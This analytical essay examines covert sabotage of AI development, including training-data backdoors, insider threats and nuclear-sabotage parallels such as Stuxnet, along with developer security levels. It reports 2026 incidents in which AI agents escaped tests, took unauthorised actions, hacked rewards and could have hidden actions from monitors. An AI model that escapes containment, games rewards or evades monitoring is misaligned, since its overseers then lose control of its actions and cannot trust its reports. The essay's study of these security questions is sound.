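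The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues measured how much more unpredictable each model's text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale meant noticeably garbled output, and the poisoned models showed increases above 200.

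The team found the same pattern with other faults. In one experiment, the trigger made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. In another, the team fine-tuned two finished models, training them further on a smaller set of examples, and the trigger made them comply with harmful requests. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the team increased the clean data a hundredfold.

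Planting a narrow fault in a rival's model through its training data does not slow the rival down. Help Net Security takes the finding to mean that contaminating the data would be a cheap form of sabotage, and it may well be a cheap way to plant such a fault. But the poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, and the fine-tuned ones did about as well on standard tests of ability as models trained on clean data. This was by design, since a backdoor is meant to stay hidden. In the formula, the share of work wasted is close to zero. The developer reaches each capability on the same date as it would have otherwise, but its model has a weakness the developer doesn't know about.

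To slow a developer by corrupting its training data, an attacker would have to make the model worse at most things. Souly and colleagues did not test this, and their result gives no reason to expect that a few hundred documents would be enough. Developers would also see a general decline in the measurements they watch during training. The activists who began planting corrupted text in January 2026 for AI companies to collect face both problems if they hope to slow the industry.

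These backdoors also may not survive in a finished product. The language-switching fault gradually weakened when the team continued training on clean data alone, and how quickly it weakened varied with how they had introduced it. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive the safety training that companies apply before release, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. Their largest model was small by current standards. Salpekar and colleagues designed Meta's training system for models that use between 70 billion and 900 billion parameters at a time.

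### When a developer stops trusting its results

A planted fault can still cause delay once the developer finds or suspects it, because the developer may recheck all the work the intruder could have reached. The clean-up then grows with the amount of work in doubt, which can be far more than the amount damaged.

If a fault wastes 5% of a developer's work for two months, the direct loss is about three days. If the developer then verifies everything it produced in those two months, and checking takes a third as long as the original work, it loses another 20 days, so most of the delay comes from its own decision to check.

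Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that China could plant malicious code in American training runs, or simply claim to have done so, and that either might prevent the United States from trusting its own models for sensitive work. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) A decisive strategic advantage relies on using AI for military purposes, so a government afraid to use its best models would find it harder to turn a technical lead into a military one. A state that mainly fears domination by a rival could value this more than several weeks of delay.

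A false claim has limited effect because the developer can demand evidence, run its own checks or accept the risk. If repeated warnings prove false, people will stop believing them. A government is more likely to hesitate over a model that controls weapons than a company is over one that answers customers' questions, so the same claim could delay military use while commercial development continues.

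How much trust a developer can recover depends on where the fault might be. Meta has a tool that runs identical training on different servers and compares the results, which should match exactly. A server whose result differs is probably faulty, so the tool helps rule out bad hardware. It can't detect corrupted data or an error in the shared code, because every server would then produce the same wrong result. Because developers now train models partly with the help of other AIs, doubts about one model can also extend to the models it helped build.

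Distrust can also spread to colleagues. A company that suspects an insider may restrict who can see or change its code, which slows its researchers even if the suspicion is unfounded. When it is unfounded, the slowdown has no clear end, because the company would struggle to prove that none of its staff is working against it.

### Losing key people

A rival can also slow a project by depriving it of the people who know how to run it. The formula still gives a rough estimate of the delay, using the time needed to replace someone instead of the time to detection. If a team works 20% slower for six months after its leader leaves, it loses about five weeks. The loss is greater if the leader knew things that nobody had written down, and smaller if the team already shared the work.

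Companies hire each other's researchers openly and legally. In April 2026 ByteDance hired Guo Daya from DeepSeek, another leading Chinese AI developer. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) cites a Chinese press report that his pay could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year. Such hiring is covert interference only if someone secretly arranges it to weaken the previous employer. Few rivals would need secrecy, since an open offer has the same effect and also gives them the researcher's skills.

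Large developers lose senior people even without covert interference. OhmyNews' *빅테크 왕좌를 버린 인재들, 중국 AI 역사를 다시 쓰다* describes three departures from Chinese companies in the first half of 2026. Lin Junyang, the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, resigned in March, the day after he learned of a plan to split up his team. Wang Yunhe, who ran Huawei's main AI laboratory, left the same month, and Gu Quanquan left ByteDance's AI research group in June. All three went on to start-ups. It is hard to tell how much each departure set the company back, because a large developer has other capable researchers and its results depend on many other factors. But companies that regularly cope with such losses are unlikely to stall because a rival lures away one more person.

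Violence against researchers would be much more serious. Delaney lists frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers among the measures China might take, ranking them as more severe than unattributed sabotage of data centres but less severe than missile strikes. He expects the more severe measures to be much less likely. A project would directly lose about as much knowledge from a killing as from a resignation, but the fear could do it more harm, since colleagues might refuse to work on it or leave the field.

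## What covert campaigns against nuclear programmes achieved

Iran's nuclear programme is the best-documented target of covert interference with a strategic technology. The United States and Israel tried to slow it with malware in the 2000s and bombed it in 2025. Outsiders can partly judge the results because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that monitors nuclear programmes, recorded how much equipment Iran was running.

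### Stuxnet

To use uranium in a bomb, a country must first enrich it, which means raising the share of atoms that can sustain a chain reaction. Iran enriched uranium at a plant in Natanz with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed. The Stuxnet malware broke some of these centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings.

*The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) describes how the operation came about. George W. Bush's administration considered military force politically untenable after the Iraq war. But Israel was pressing for a strike on Natanz, and negotiations alone might not have reassured it. Bush reportedly asked for a third option, and US Strategic Command suggested a cyber operation.

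The attackers tested Stuxnet in the United States in early 2006, and a Dutch mole installed it in Iran in autumn 2007, according to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026). They wanted to cause a series of failures that Iran's engineers could not explain, rather than destroy every centrifuge at once. The failures were meant to slow enrichment and allow more time to bring Iran back to negotiations.

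Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010 (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*). This type of centrifuge often broke, but not usually in such numbers. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace, puts the loss at nearly 1,000 out of 9,000, or about 11%. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges" (Institute for Science and International Security, 2010). But according to Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, nobody has published how many of the plant's control devices Stuxnet infected, so some failures may have had other causes.

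Estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused differ widely. In 2012 the journalist David Sanger reported that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Belfer Center, 2017), Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, puts it at less than three months. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, thinks Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment for a while.

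A rough calculation supports the lower estimates. If a ninth of the centrifuges had stood idle for a whole year, Iran would have lost about six weeks of enrichment. Losing 18 months would have required the same machines to stand idle for more than 13 years. The calculation leaves out the poor performance of the remaining centrifuges and the time engineers spent looking for the cause, so the real loss may have been well over six weeks. But the high estimate came from officials judging their own government's operation.

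Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, doubts that Stuxnet seriously delayed Iran's nuclear programme. From IAEA data, she concludes that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and may even have helped Iran. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), she argues that it exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden. She also points out that Iran installed more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels after Stuxnet was discovered in 2010.

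The Cato Institute reports that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. So Stuxnet did not stop the programme, but we can't calculate from these figures how much the sabotage delayed it, because nobody knows how much uranium Iran would have produced otherwise. The growth after 2010 also doesn't prove that the attack caused Iran to expand, since Iran may have planned to do so anyway.

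Stuxnet could also have caused delay after its discovery. Zero Day reports that Iranian engineers lost confidence in their computers and equipment and suspected sabotage when something went wrong. Nobody seems to have measured how much this delayed their work.

Slayton estimates the operation probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran. The attackers had to learn how the plant's engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges. Such knowledge isn't generally stored on computers, so they needed spies as well as programmers. But she thinks both sides valued the outcome at much more than they spent. Even a few months' delay may have been worth the expense to a government that saw an Israeli air strike as the likely alternative.

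### False simulation results from fast16

In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne disclosed fast16, malware from about 2005 designed to interfere with computer simulations. A later analysis by the security company Symantec, *Fast16* (2026), concludes that the malware altered results only when engineers used the simulation software to model the explosives and uranium core of a nuclear weapon.

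According to Zero Day, the false results probably made working designs look like failures. Engineers would see too little pressure in the simulated core, change their calculations or add explosives, and fail again. The malware also spread to other computers on the same network, so rerunning the simulation on another machine gave the same false result. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, thinks the malware could have wasted a lot of the engineers' time and damaged their morale.

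Nobody knows whether the interference worked. Symantec leaves open whether the engineers saw false failures, false successes or merely odd results, and thinks an expert might have noticed inconsistencies. The attackers wrote code for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and apparently added support for an older version after a newer one. This may mean that the engineers blamed the new version for their problems and went back to the old one. That suggests the interference disrupted some of their work, but it doesn't show for how long.

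It is also unclear how much of a weapons programme there was to delay. US intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, while Israeli and German agencies believed it had resumed in 2005. Albright thinks work continued on a much smaller scale, using simulations without physical tests. The programme also had design problems before 2003, so any delay from fast16 would be hard to separate from the delay caused by Iran's own engineers.

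The evidence that the United States made fast16 is circumstantial. SentinelOne's researchers first found its name in a tool that hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and leaked in 2017, and the context implied that the NSA or an ally had created it. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that SentinelOne thinks the United States may have developed it. In *Fast16 Malware* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier writes that a state almost certainly made it, probably the United States. According to Zero Day, Israel or another American ally could also have made it. Albright thinks Iran was the likely target because of the timing and the focus on uranium, but he cannot rule out North Korea or Syria.

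### Open attacks on Iraq and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. Israel acknowledged the raid, so Iraq knew at once what it had lost and who was responsible.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor had mixed effects. It forced Iraq to take a slower, harder technical route to a bomb. But Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme before the raid, and the raid prompted it to start one in secret. The programme was badly run, but within ten years Iraq was close to being able to make a nuclear weapon. The 1991 Gulf War and subsequent inspections then ended the programme.

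Saddam Hussein might have started a weapons programme later even without the raid, so its effect on his commitment is a matter of judgement. But if Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid delayed the route Israel could see and made Iraq more determined to take a hidden one. A covert attacker can avoid this effect for as long as the target blames its own mistakes, as the managers at Natanz did, according to Aanonsen, while Stuxnet was breaking their centrifuges.

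Iran's programme survived the covert campaign, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed several of its nuclear sites, including Natanz. Early American estimates of the delay again differed widely. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was one to two years.

Neither estimate established what had happened to the uranium Iran had already enriched. The IAEA estimated that before the attacks Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the level normally used in weapons. After the attacks Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer check the stockpile.

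Iranian sites were bombed again in 2026. Satellite images published by Zero Day show damage at the Parchin military complex, including a site linked to Iran's weapons programme before 2004. The images show damage to buildings, but a reliable estimate of the delay would also depend on what equipment, material and staff survived. The new strikes suggest that the earlier ones had not removed the attackers' concerns.

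By then, more than 18 years after the mole installed Stuxnet, Iran still had no known nuclear weapon, a fact that supporters of sabotage can fairly cite. But there is no good way to tell how much of the delay came from sabotage, because over the same period Iran also faced sanctions, negotiated, and made its own decisions about how far to go. In North Korea, the United States reportedly used cyber operations to disrupt missile tests, but the Cato Institute concludes that the operations failed to halt the country's weapons development.

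### The trade-off between speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) offers an explanation for such modest results. A covert cyber operation exploits weaknesses in a system that somebody else designed and can change. The attacker must find a weakness, get in unnoticed, and stay unnoticed until the operation has had its effect. A victim that finds the malware can delete it and fix the weakness.

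Maschmeyer argues that these demands force attackers to trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly the operation produces an effect. Intensity combines how severe the damage is with how many targets it reaches. Control is how far the attacker commands the target's systems and the effects of the attack. Attackers in a hurry have less time to learn how the target works, so they make more mistakes. Doing more damage usually requires breaking into more systems, which raises the risk of discovery. More careful preparation can reduce that risk but takes longer.

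He tested this on five operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017 that researchers attribute to Russian-backed hackers. He expected the trade-off to be relatively mild there because Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions and many Ukrainian facilities used Russian technology. None of the five measurably helped Russia reach its goals. The table compares them with Stuxnet and fast16.

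| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Limits of the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's election systems, 2014 | 3 months | Partial disruption | Defenders ended it within 20 hours |
| Ukraine's power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Power cuts | Defenders ended them within 6 hours |
| Ukraine's power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Partial disruption | Defenders ended it within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Large-scale economic disruption | It spread automatically, including outside Ukraine |
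| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Disruption at about 200 targets | The effects were temporary and reversible |
| Stuxnet | 5 years | About 1,000 centrifuges broken | It spread beyond Natanz, which led to its discovery |
| fast16 | Unknown | False simulation results | Unknown |

Stuxnet fits the theory well. It took years to develop, and its makers kept the damage small so that it would stay hidden. It still spread beyond Natanz, and a Belarusian antivirus company then discovered it. The five years in the table cover its whole development, but an early version was already in place in 2007, about two years after preparations began.

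It is harder to say whether fast16 fits the theory. Its makers appear to have controlled it well, since they designed it to stay inside the target's network and it remained publicly unknown for two decades. Under the theory, we would then expect slow preparation or weak effects. Its support for up to ten versions of the target's software suggests slow preparation, but its effect is unknown, so nobody can fully test the theory against this case.

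The case also shows why the known record may understate how effective covert interference is. Researchers can study only operations that have been discovered, and discovery is a kind of failure for the attacker. Successful operations may still be hidden or look like the target's own incompetence. Fast16 came to light only because hackers stole from the NSA and because SentinelOne's researchers, after years of trying, deciphered the code with the help of AI.

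Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, has other reasons for thinking that Maschmeyer underestimates the potential of cyber operations. In a reply in Lawfare, Healey (2022) accepts that the trade-off describes real difficulties but argues that Maschmeyer overlooks several factors. According to Aanonsen's summary of the dispute, Healey points to the combined effect of repeated operations and suggests that states have achieved little partly because they have not yet been willing to take bigger risks. Maschmeyer (2022) answered that the trade-off applies in any context because every cyber operation depends on secrecy, and that these operations tend to work less well the more important and urgent the goal is.

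Fast16 gives Healey's point about repetition some support. If the same attackers were behind Fast16 and Stuxnet, they interfered with Iran's weapon design and its uranium supply in the same few years. Lindsay too has come to see Stuxnet as part of two decades of secret campaigns, according to a Hertie School event announcement. A campaign could cause a longer delay than any single operation, but the available estimates cover only Stuxnet.

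### How AI programmes differ as targets

Every nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so an attacker can concentrate on a country's supply of these materials. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but developers already own millions of them and keep buying more. At current rates of growth, a developer that lost a ninth of its chips, the share of centrifuges that Iran lost, would be about seven weeks behind at first and less than three weeks behind a year later.

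Maschmeyer expects covert cyber operations to shift the balance between rivals only when the rivals are closely matched and neither is growing exponentially. The United States and China may meet the first condition, depending on whether we compare their best models or their stocks of chips. They don't meet the second while the world's AI compute more than doubles each year. But Maschmeyer also says these two countries might find such operations worthwhile, because the stakes are high and open force risks nuclear war. They may well try covert sabotage even if it achieves little.

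AI is also harder to delay because several private companies are working towards the same capabilities. Suppose a saboteur sets the leading American developer back by a year but leaves alone a competitor that was four months behind it. The best American model would arrive only about four months late. To delay the whole country by a year, the saboteur would have to interfere with every developer less than a year behind the leader, and each additional target increases the risk of discovery.

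Knowledge survives sabotage in both nuclear and AI programmes. Iran's engineers still knew how to build centrifuges after Stuxnet broke some. But AI knowledge is easier to obtain. No country publishes a working bomb design or gives away weapons-grade uranium, whereas AI developers publish some of their methods and anyone can download an open-weight model. A state set back by sabotage could build on what others had released.

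AI developers can also test the actual model on new tasks, so it would be difficult to convince them that a good finished model was a failure. According to Albright's account, Iran relied on simulations because it was not carrying out physical tests, which made those simulations an attractive target. An AI method still at the stage of small experiments would be easier to discredit than a finished model.

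SentinelOne believes that expensive scientific computing will attract more of this kind of sabotage. *Fast16* (Paganini, 2026) quotes SentinelOne's researchers as saying that checking a calculation on a separate system would have exposed the tampering. AI developers could use the same defence on small experiments by repeating some of them on isolated machines with independently installed software. Repeating a frontier training run just to check it would be far too expensive.

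AI is in some ways an easier target than a nuclear programme. Slayton finds that causing a particular kind of physical damage is much harder than breaking into a computer network. An attacker who wants to corrupt an AI project's code or data needs neither the knowledge to break a centrifuge nor a mole inside an isolated underground plant.

But the short timescale makes the attacker's task harder. An operation that takes five years to prepare cannot stop a breakthrough that its target expects next year. The attacker would have to break in long before knowing whether the project was dangerous, and then keep up as the developer changed its software. AI may speed up that preparation. Maschmeyer acknowledged in 2021 that AI could change the trade-off, and his evidence comes from operations that human experts planned without today's models. But defenders have the same tools, as the deciphering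 of fast16 shows.

The legal position is different too. Iran had accepted limits under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors found that it had not declared all its nuclear activities. No comparable treaty limits AI. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider what this means for attacks on China's AI data. They think China's AI research is very unlikely to count as an armed attack, so the United States could not invoke self-defence to justify using force against it. They think carefully limited data poisoning could still be lawful because it would probably not count as force, but they do not advocate it.

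Inspections also help an attacker judge how well its sabotage is working. The IAEA's figures showed that Iran was still enriching uranium after Stuxnet. A state that secretly interferes with an AI developer has no such figures.

The attackers hoped to slow Iran's nuclear programme until Iran returned to negotiations. In November 2013 Iran agreed to freeze parts of the programme temporarily, although Stuxnet's role in that decision is unknown. Without talks or agreed limits on AI, delaying AI development by a few months could not lead to a similar freeze.

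## How the targeted developer responds

A developer that suspects interference has to protect its own work, because no inspectorate will do it, and most protections slow research. The best evidence of how much they slow it comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their security after their own AI agents reached computers outside their tests. The companies used many of the defences they would need against a rival, although no rival caused these incidents.

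### Security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker each would probably stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, applies the scale to research methods, which are harder to protect than weights because they also exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. The table gives examples of the measures the 2026 paper adds at each level.

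| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures for research methods | Burden on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Monitoring software on key computers | Minimal |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Sensitive work shared only with teams that need it | Minimal |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Screening of new staff, no personal devices | Noticeable |
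| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | No outside AI coding assistants, strict travel rules | Major |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No remote work, living quarters on site | Severe |

The wording for SL5 is weaker than for the other levels: such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop those operations.

Developers do not publish their security level, so outsiders have to estimate it. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with developers on security against states. In a May 2025 talk, she guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts frontier companies at about SL3. It also mentions a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorised users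 reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. If these estimates are right, a foreign intelligence service could probably still get into a leading developer's systems.

RAND designed the levels around theft, so they are an imperfect guide to defending against sabotage. A limit on how fast data can leave a building, for example, makes it harder to copy the weights but doesn't stop anyone from corrupting them. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers both theft and sabotage. Its threat model is an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

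### Tighter security and isolation

Under the draft standard, developers would move their most sensitive work to a network with no outside connections. They would keep the weights in separate enclaves that run only code the developer has tested and signed. Two people would have to approve certain powerful commands. Under that rule, the Beijing engineer who deleted 89 terabytes of his firm's data might have needed a colleague's approval.

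These rules slow research. Programmers could not try out code interactively inside an enclave, and each change would have to wait for approval. If these restrictions added one day to a four-day experiment, a team working on one experiment at a time would complete 20% fewer experiments. The draft limits the delay by allowing faster, less controlled experiments elsewhere on the isolated network.

Isolation makes the next attack harder because the attacker then needs an insider or a tampered component, as the attackers at Natanz needed a mole. But training data still has to come from outside. Under the draft, the developer would hold all of it in a separate area until automated checks had cleared it, and people would review suspicious items. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available checks would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

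A developer also can't build all this after an attack, because secure buildings and specialised hardware take years to plan. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. A developer attacked before then would have to make do with quicker measures.

Anthropic took such measures in April 2026 because it thought its exposure was growing faster than its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer. The effort therefore took up to about three months of many people's time, but much of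 that time came from product work, so it probably delayed new models by much less.

### Staff vetting

The draft standard sorts staff into five tiers, and the top two require interviews with the employee and with people who know them. Two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times in the most sensitive areas. The interviews would slow hiring, and the two-person rule would take trusted staff away from other work to act as escorts. Thiergart warned in her talk that American government clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that developers depend on many foreign technical staff they may be unable to replace.

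Background checks might not have stopped the insiders in the two Chinese cases, who apparently acted over access to computing power. Monitoring and two-person approval would probably have helped more.

A trained foreign agent is harder still to identify. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how much any one employee can access. They also suggest compulsory holidays and job rotation at SL4, since whoever takes over the work may notice irregularities. Finding a hidden fault sooner would shorten the delay it causes.

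### Spreading work over more sites

A project spread over several sites loses less in a single fire or attack. MIRI adds that distributed hardware may come from different manufacturers and belong to different operators, so malware that works on some of it may fail on the rest. Operators could also switch off the power before an attack reached most of the machines.

Training one model across distant sites is much harder than storing backups or running separate experiments there, because the sites must keep exchanging updates to the model, which may come about every 20 seconds in a large run. The fast links this requires also give an attacker another way in. The draft standard would therefore keep each weight enclave in one building and use encrypted drives for large transfers.

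Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can secure long-distance links against states. If no one can, they think training across distant sites may be impossible at SL5 or need methods very different from current ones. One speculative example is for sites doing reinforcement learning to exchange updates once a day on physical drives.

The amount of data would be manageable, since a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes. The problem is the delay between exchanges, because a site that updated its model every 20 seconds would make 4,320 updates between daily exchanges, and the copies could diverge. As of March 2026, distance training at the highest security level was still an idea for researchers to explore.

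For now, a developer gains more from keeping backups and smaller projects at other sites than from splitting its main training run between sites. Spreading work this way protects better against physical damage than against intruders, because each additional site has its own staff and suppliers, and an intruder may need only one weak point.

### Secrecy

A developer may also hide its methods from outsiders and from most of its own staff. Thiergart points out that stolen research can help an attacker plan sabotage, so secrecy makes the next attack harder.

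It also keeps researchers from learning from each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, but SL5 would bar anyone from working in more than one of the most secret groups. Thiergart considers the strict separation typical of secret government programmes prohibitively costly for AI developers. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed that strong measures would greatly reduce productivity, but disagreed about whether the added security justified the loss.

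According to RAND, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If secrecy rules slowed this progress by a fifth, the developer would fall about ten weeks further behind in algorithms each year. Unlike the lag from destroyed chips, this lag would keep growing until the developer relaxed the rules.

Secrecy can also help a saboteur who is already inside, because fewer colleagues see each piece of work and have the chance to notice that something is wrong with it.

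### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their work.

| Developer | What stopped | When | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | From July | Limited code execution returned "fairly quickly" |
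| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Disclosed on 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold on 18 August, restarted on 28 August | At least ten days |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | After the incidents | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | After the incidents | Several weeks, with some work still paused on 31 August |
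| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |

OpenAI stopped more of its work than Anthropic did and had a second reason for caution. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company's new model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance if given the right tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for stronger protections. Ten days later OpenAI restarted the large run, according to JOPR's *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*.

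Anthropic used its pauses to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation of its tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It had already slowed down earlier in the year for other reasons. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model learned to earn rewards without doing the task properly. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks models train on) for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of those in use as faulty.

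Neither company has published an estimate of how much later its models will arrive. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days, a reasonable ceiling on the direct delay to the work they covered. The true delay was probably shorter, since other research could continue and the chips were still available. But new safeguards can keep slowing work after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it checks. If half of a developer's useful computing needed such monitoring, it would be about five weeks behind at current rates of compute growth, and new chips would not reduce that lag.

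A safety scare can therefore slow a developer more than moderate hardware damage can. A developer that loses a fifth of its chips can cut other uses and keep its research going, but OpenAI stopped important training while its chips still worked. Suspected sabotage could have a similar effect, because a developer that finds an intruder has reason to stop every run the intruder could have reached. But it also has reason to restart quickly, since the rival may have wanted the pause.

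Commercial competition also limits these pauses. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cites Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, as saying that developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards instead of fixing a delay in advance. But it also quotes a comment that market pressure will partly decide how long such efforts last. OpenAI's second stoppage came only weeks after the first, which suggests that the first was too short to find all the weaknesses.

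During its 11-day pause in training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted systems, and they found previously unknown flaws and configuration errors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and blocked internet access before it resumed training. An outside attacker might have exploited some of the same flaws, so the pause probably made sabotage harder too.

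Some weaknesses may remain. On 22 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several more, found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

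### State takeover

If a government decides that a company can't defend itself against a foreign state, it could help without taking control. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, for example, proposes a national effort to bring American AI systems up to SL5. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need classified contracts or new legal powers to vet their staff well enough.

A government could also seize the country's chips and give them to its leading developer. In the 2026 model of attacks on compute, this nearly cancelled the effect of a medium strike. A real takeover would probably be less efficient, because engineers would have to move the project onto machines set up for other customers. If the government also demanded security clearances, foreign researchers might have to leave, and the project would then have fewer people who knew how to use the extra chips.

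A state takeover can make further sabotage harder, because a state can provide better counter-intelligence and physical protection than a company. But if the state merges the leading developers into one project, a saboteur no longer has to slow several competitors to delay the whole country. The merged project could still keep separate teams working on different approaches, though this would give up some of the speed gained by pooling resources.

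### Greater effort and retaliation

Interference may also convince the target that it needs to work faster, much as the Osirak raid made Iraq more determined to build a bomb. More money, chips and staff can make up for some of the delay. The target can also save time by cutting safety work and security checks, but that makes the next attack easier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe racing as a willingness to give up some safety for a competitive advantage. They add that a state committed to racing has reason to slow its competitors as well as speed up its own work. Such a state might well respond to interference by sabotaging the attacker's AI projects.

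In the two tabletop exercises that MIRI's essay describes, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players sabotaged each other, which slowed both sides without halting either. The essay reports that one observer had not seen even missile strikes halt AI development in these games. The sample is small, though, and the essay doesn't give the number of sessions. Players also don't face the consequences that might make a real government stop.

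Mutual sabotage doesn't necessarily help the side that is behind. Suppose one country is six months behind another, and sabotage slows both by 20%. The trailing country now needs seven and a half months to reach where the leader is today. To close the gap, it has to slow the leader by more than the leader slows it.

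## How interference spreads capabilities to other actors

A trailing country can also catch up by copying what the leader has built, and an intruder who breaks in to damage a project can often copy it. Interference spreads capabilities indirectly too, because competitors overtake a developer that has slowed down and attack tools tend to leak.

### One way in for theft and sabotage

Someone who can alter a developer's code can usually read it too, and physical access to hardware likewise allows both sabotage and spying. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, an analysis for the American site Lawfare, Shah and Feldman (2026) point out that many data centres lease space to several companies. The tenants share power, cooling and network connections, and American and Chinese companies sometimes rent space in the same building. An attacker could walk in and plant a spying device near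 another company's servers, or alter the hardware. The danger is probably greater for finished models, which developers copy to many sites to serve customers, than for large training runs in buildings of their own.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the American think tank IAPS, lists hardware tampering and the theft of weights as threats to the same data centres. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that also warns of both. According to the report, attackers could take data centres offline, and neither the sites nor the developers are secure enough to stop a state from stealing weights.

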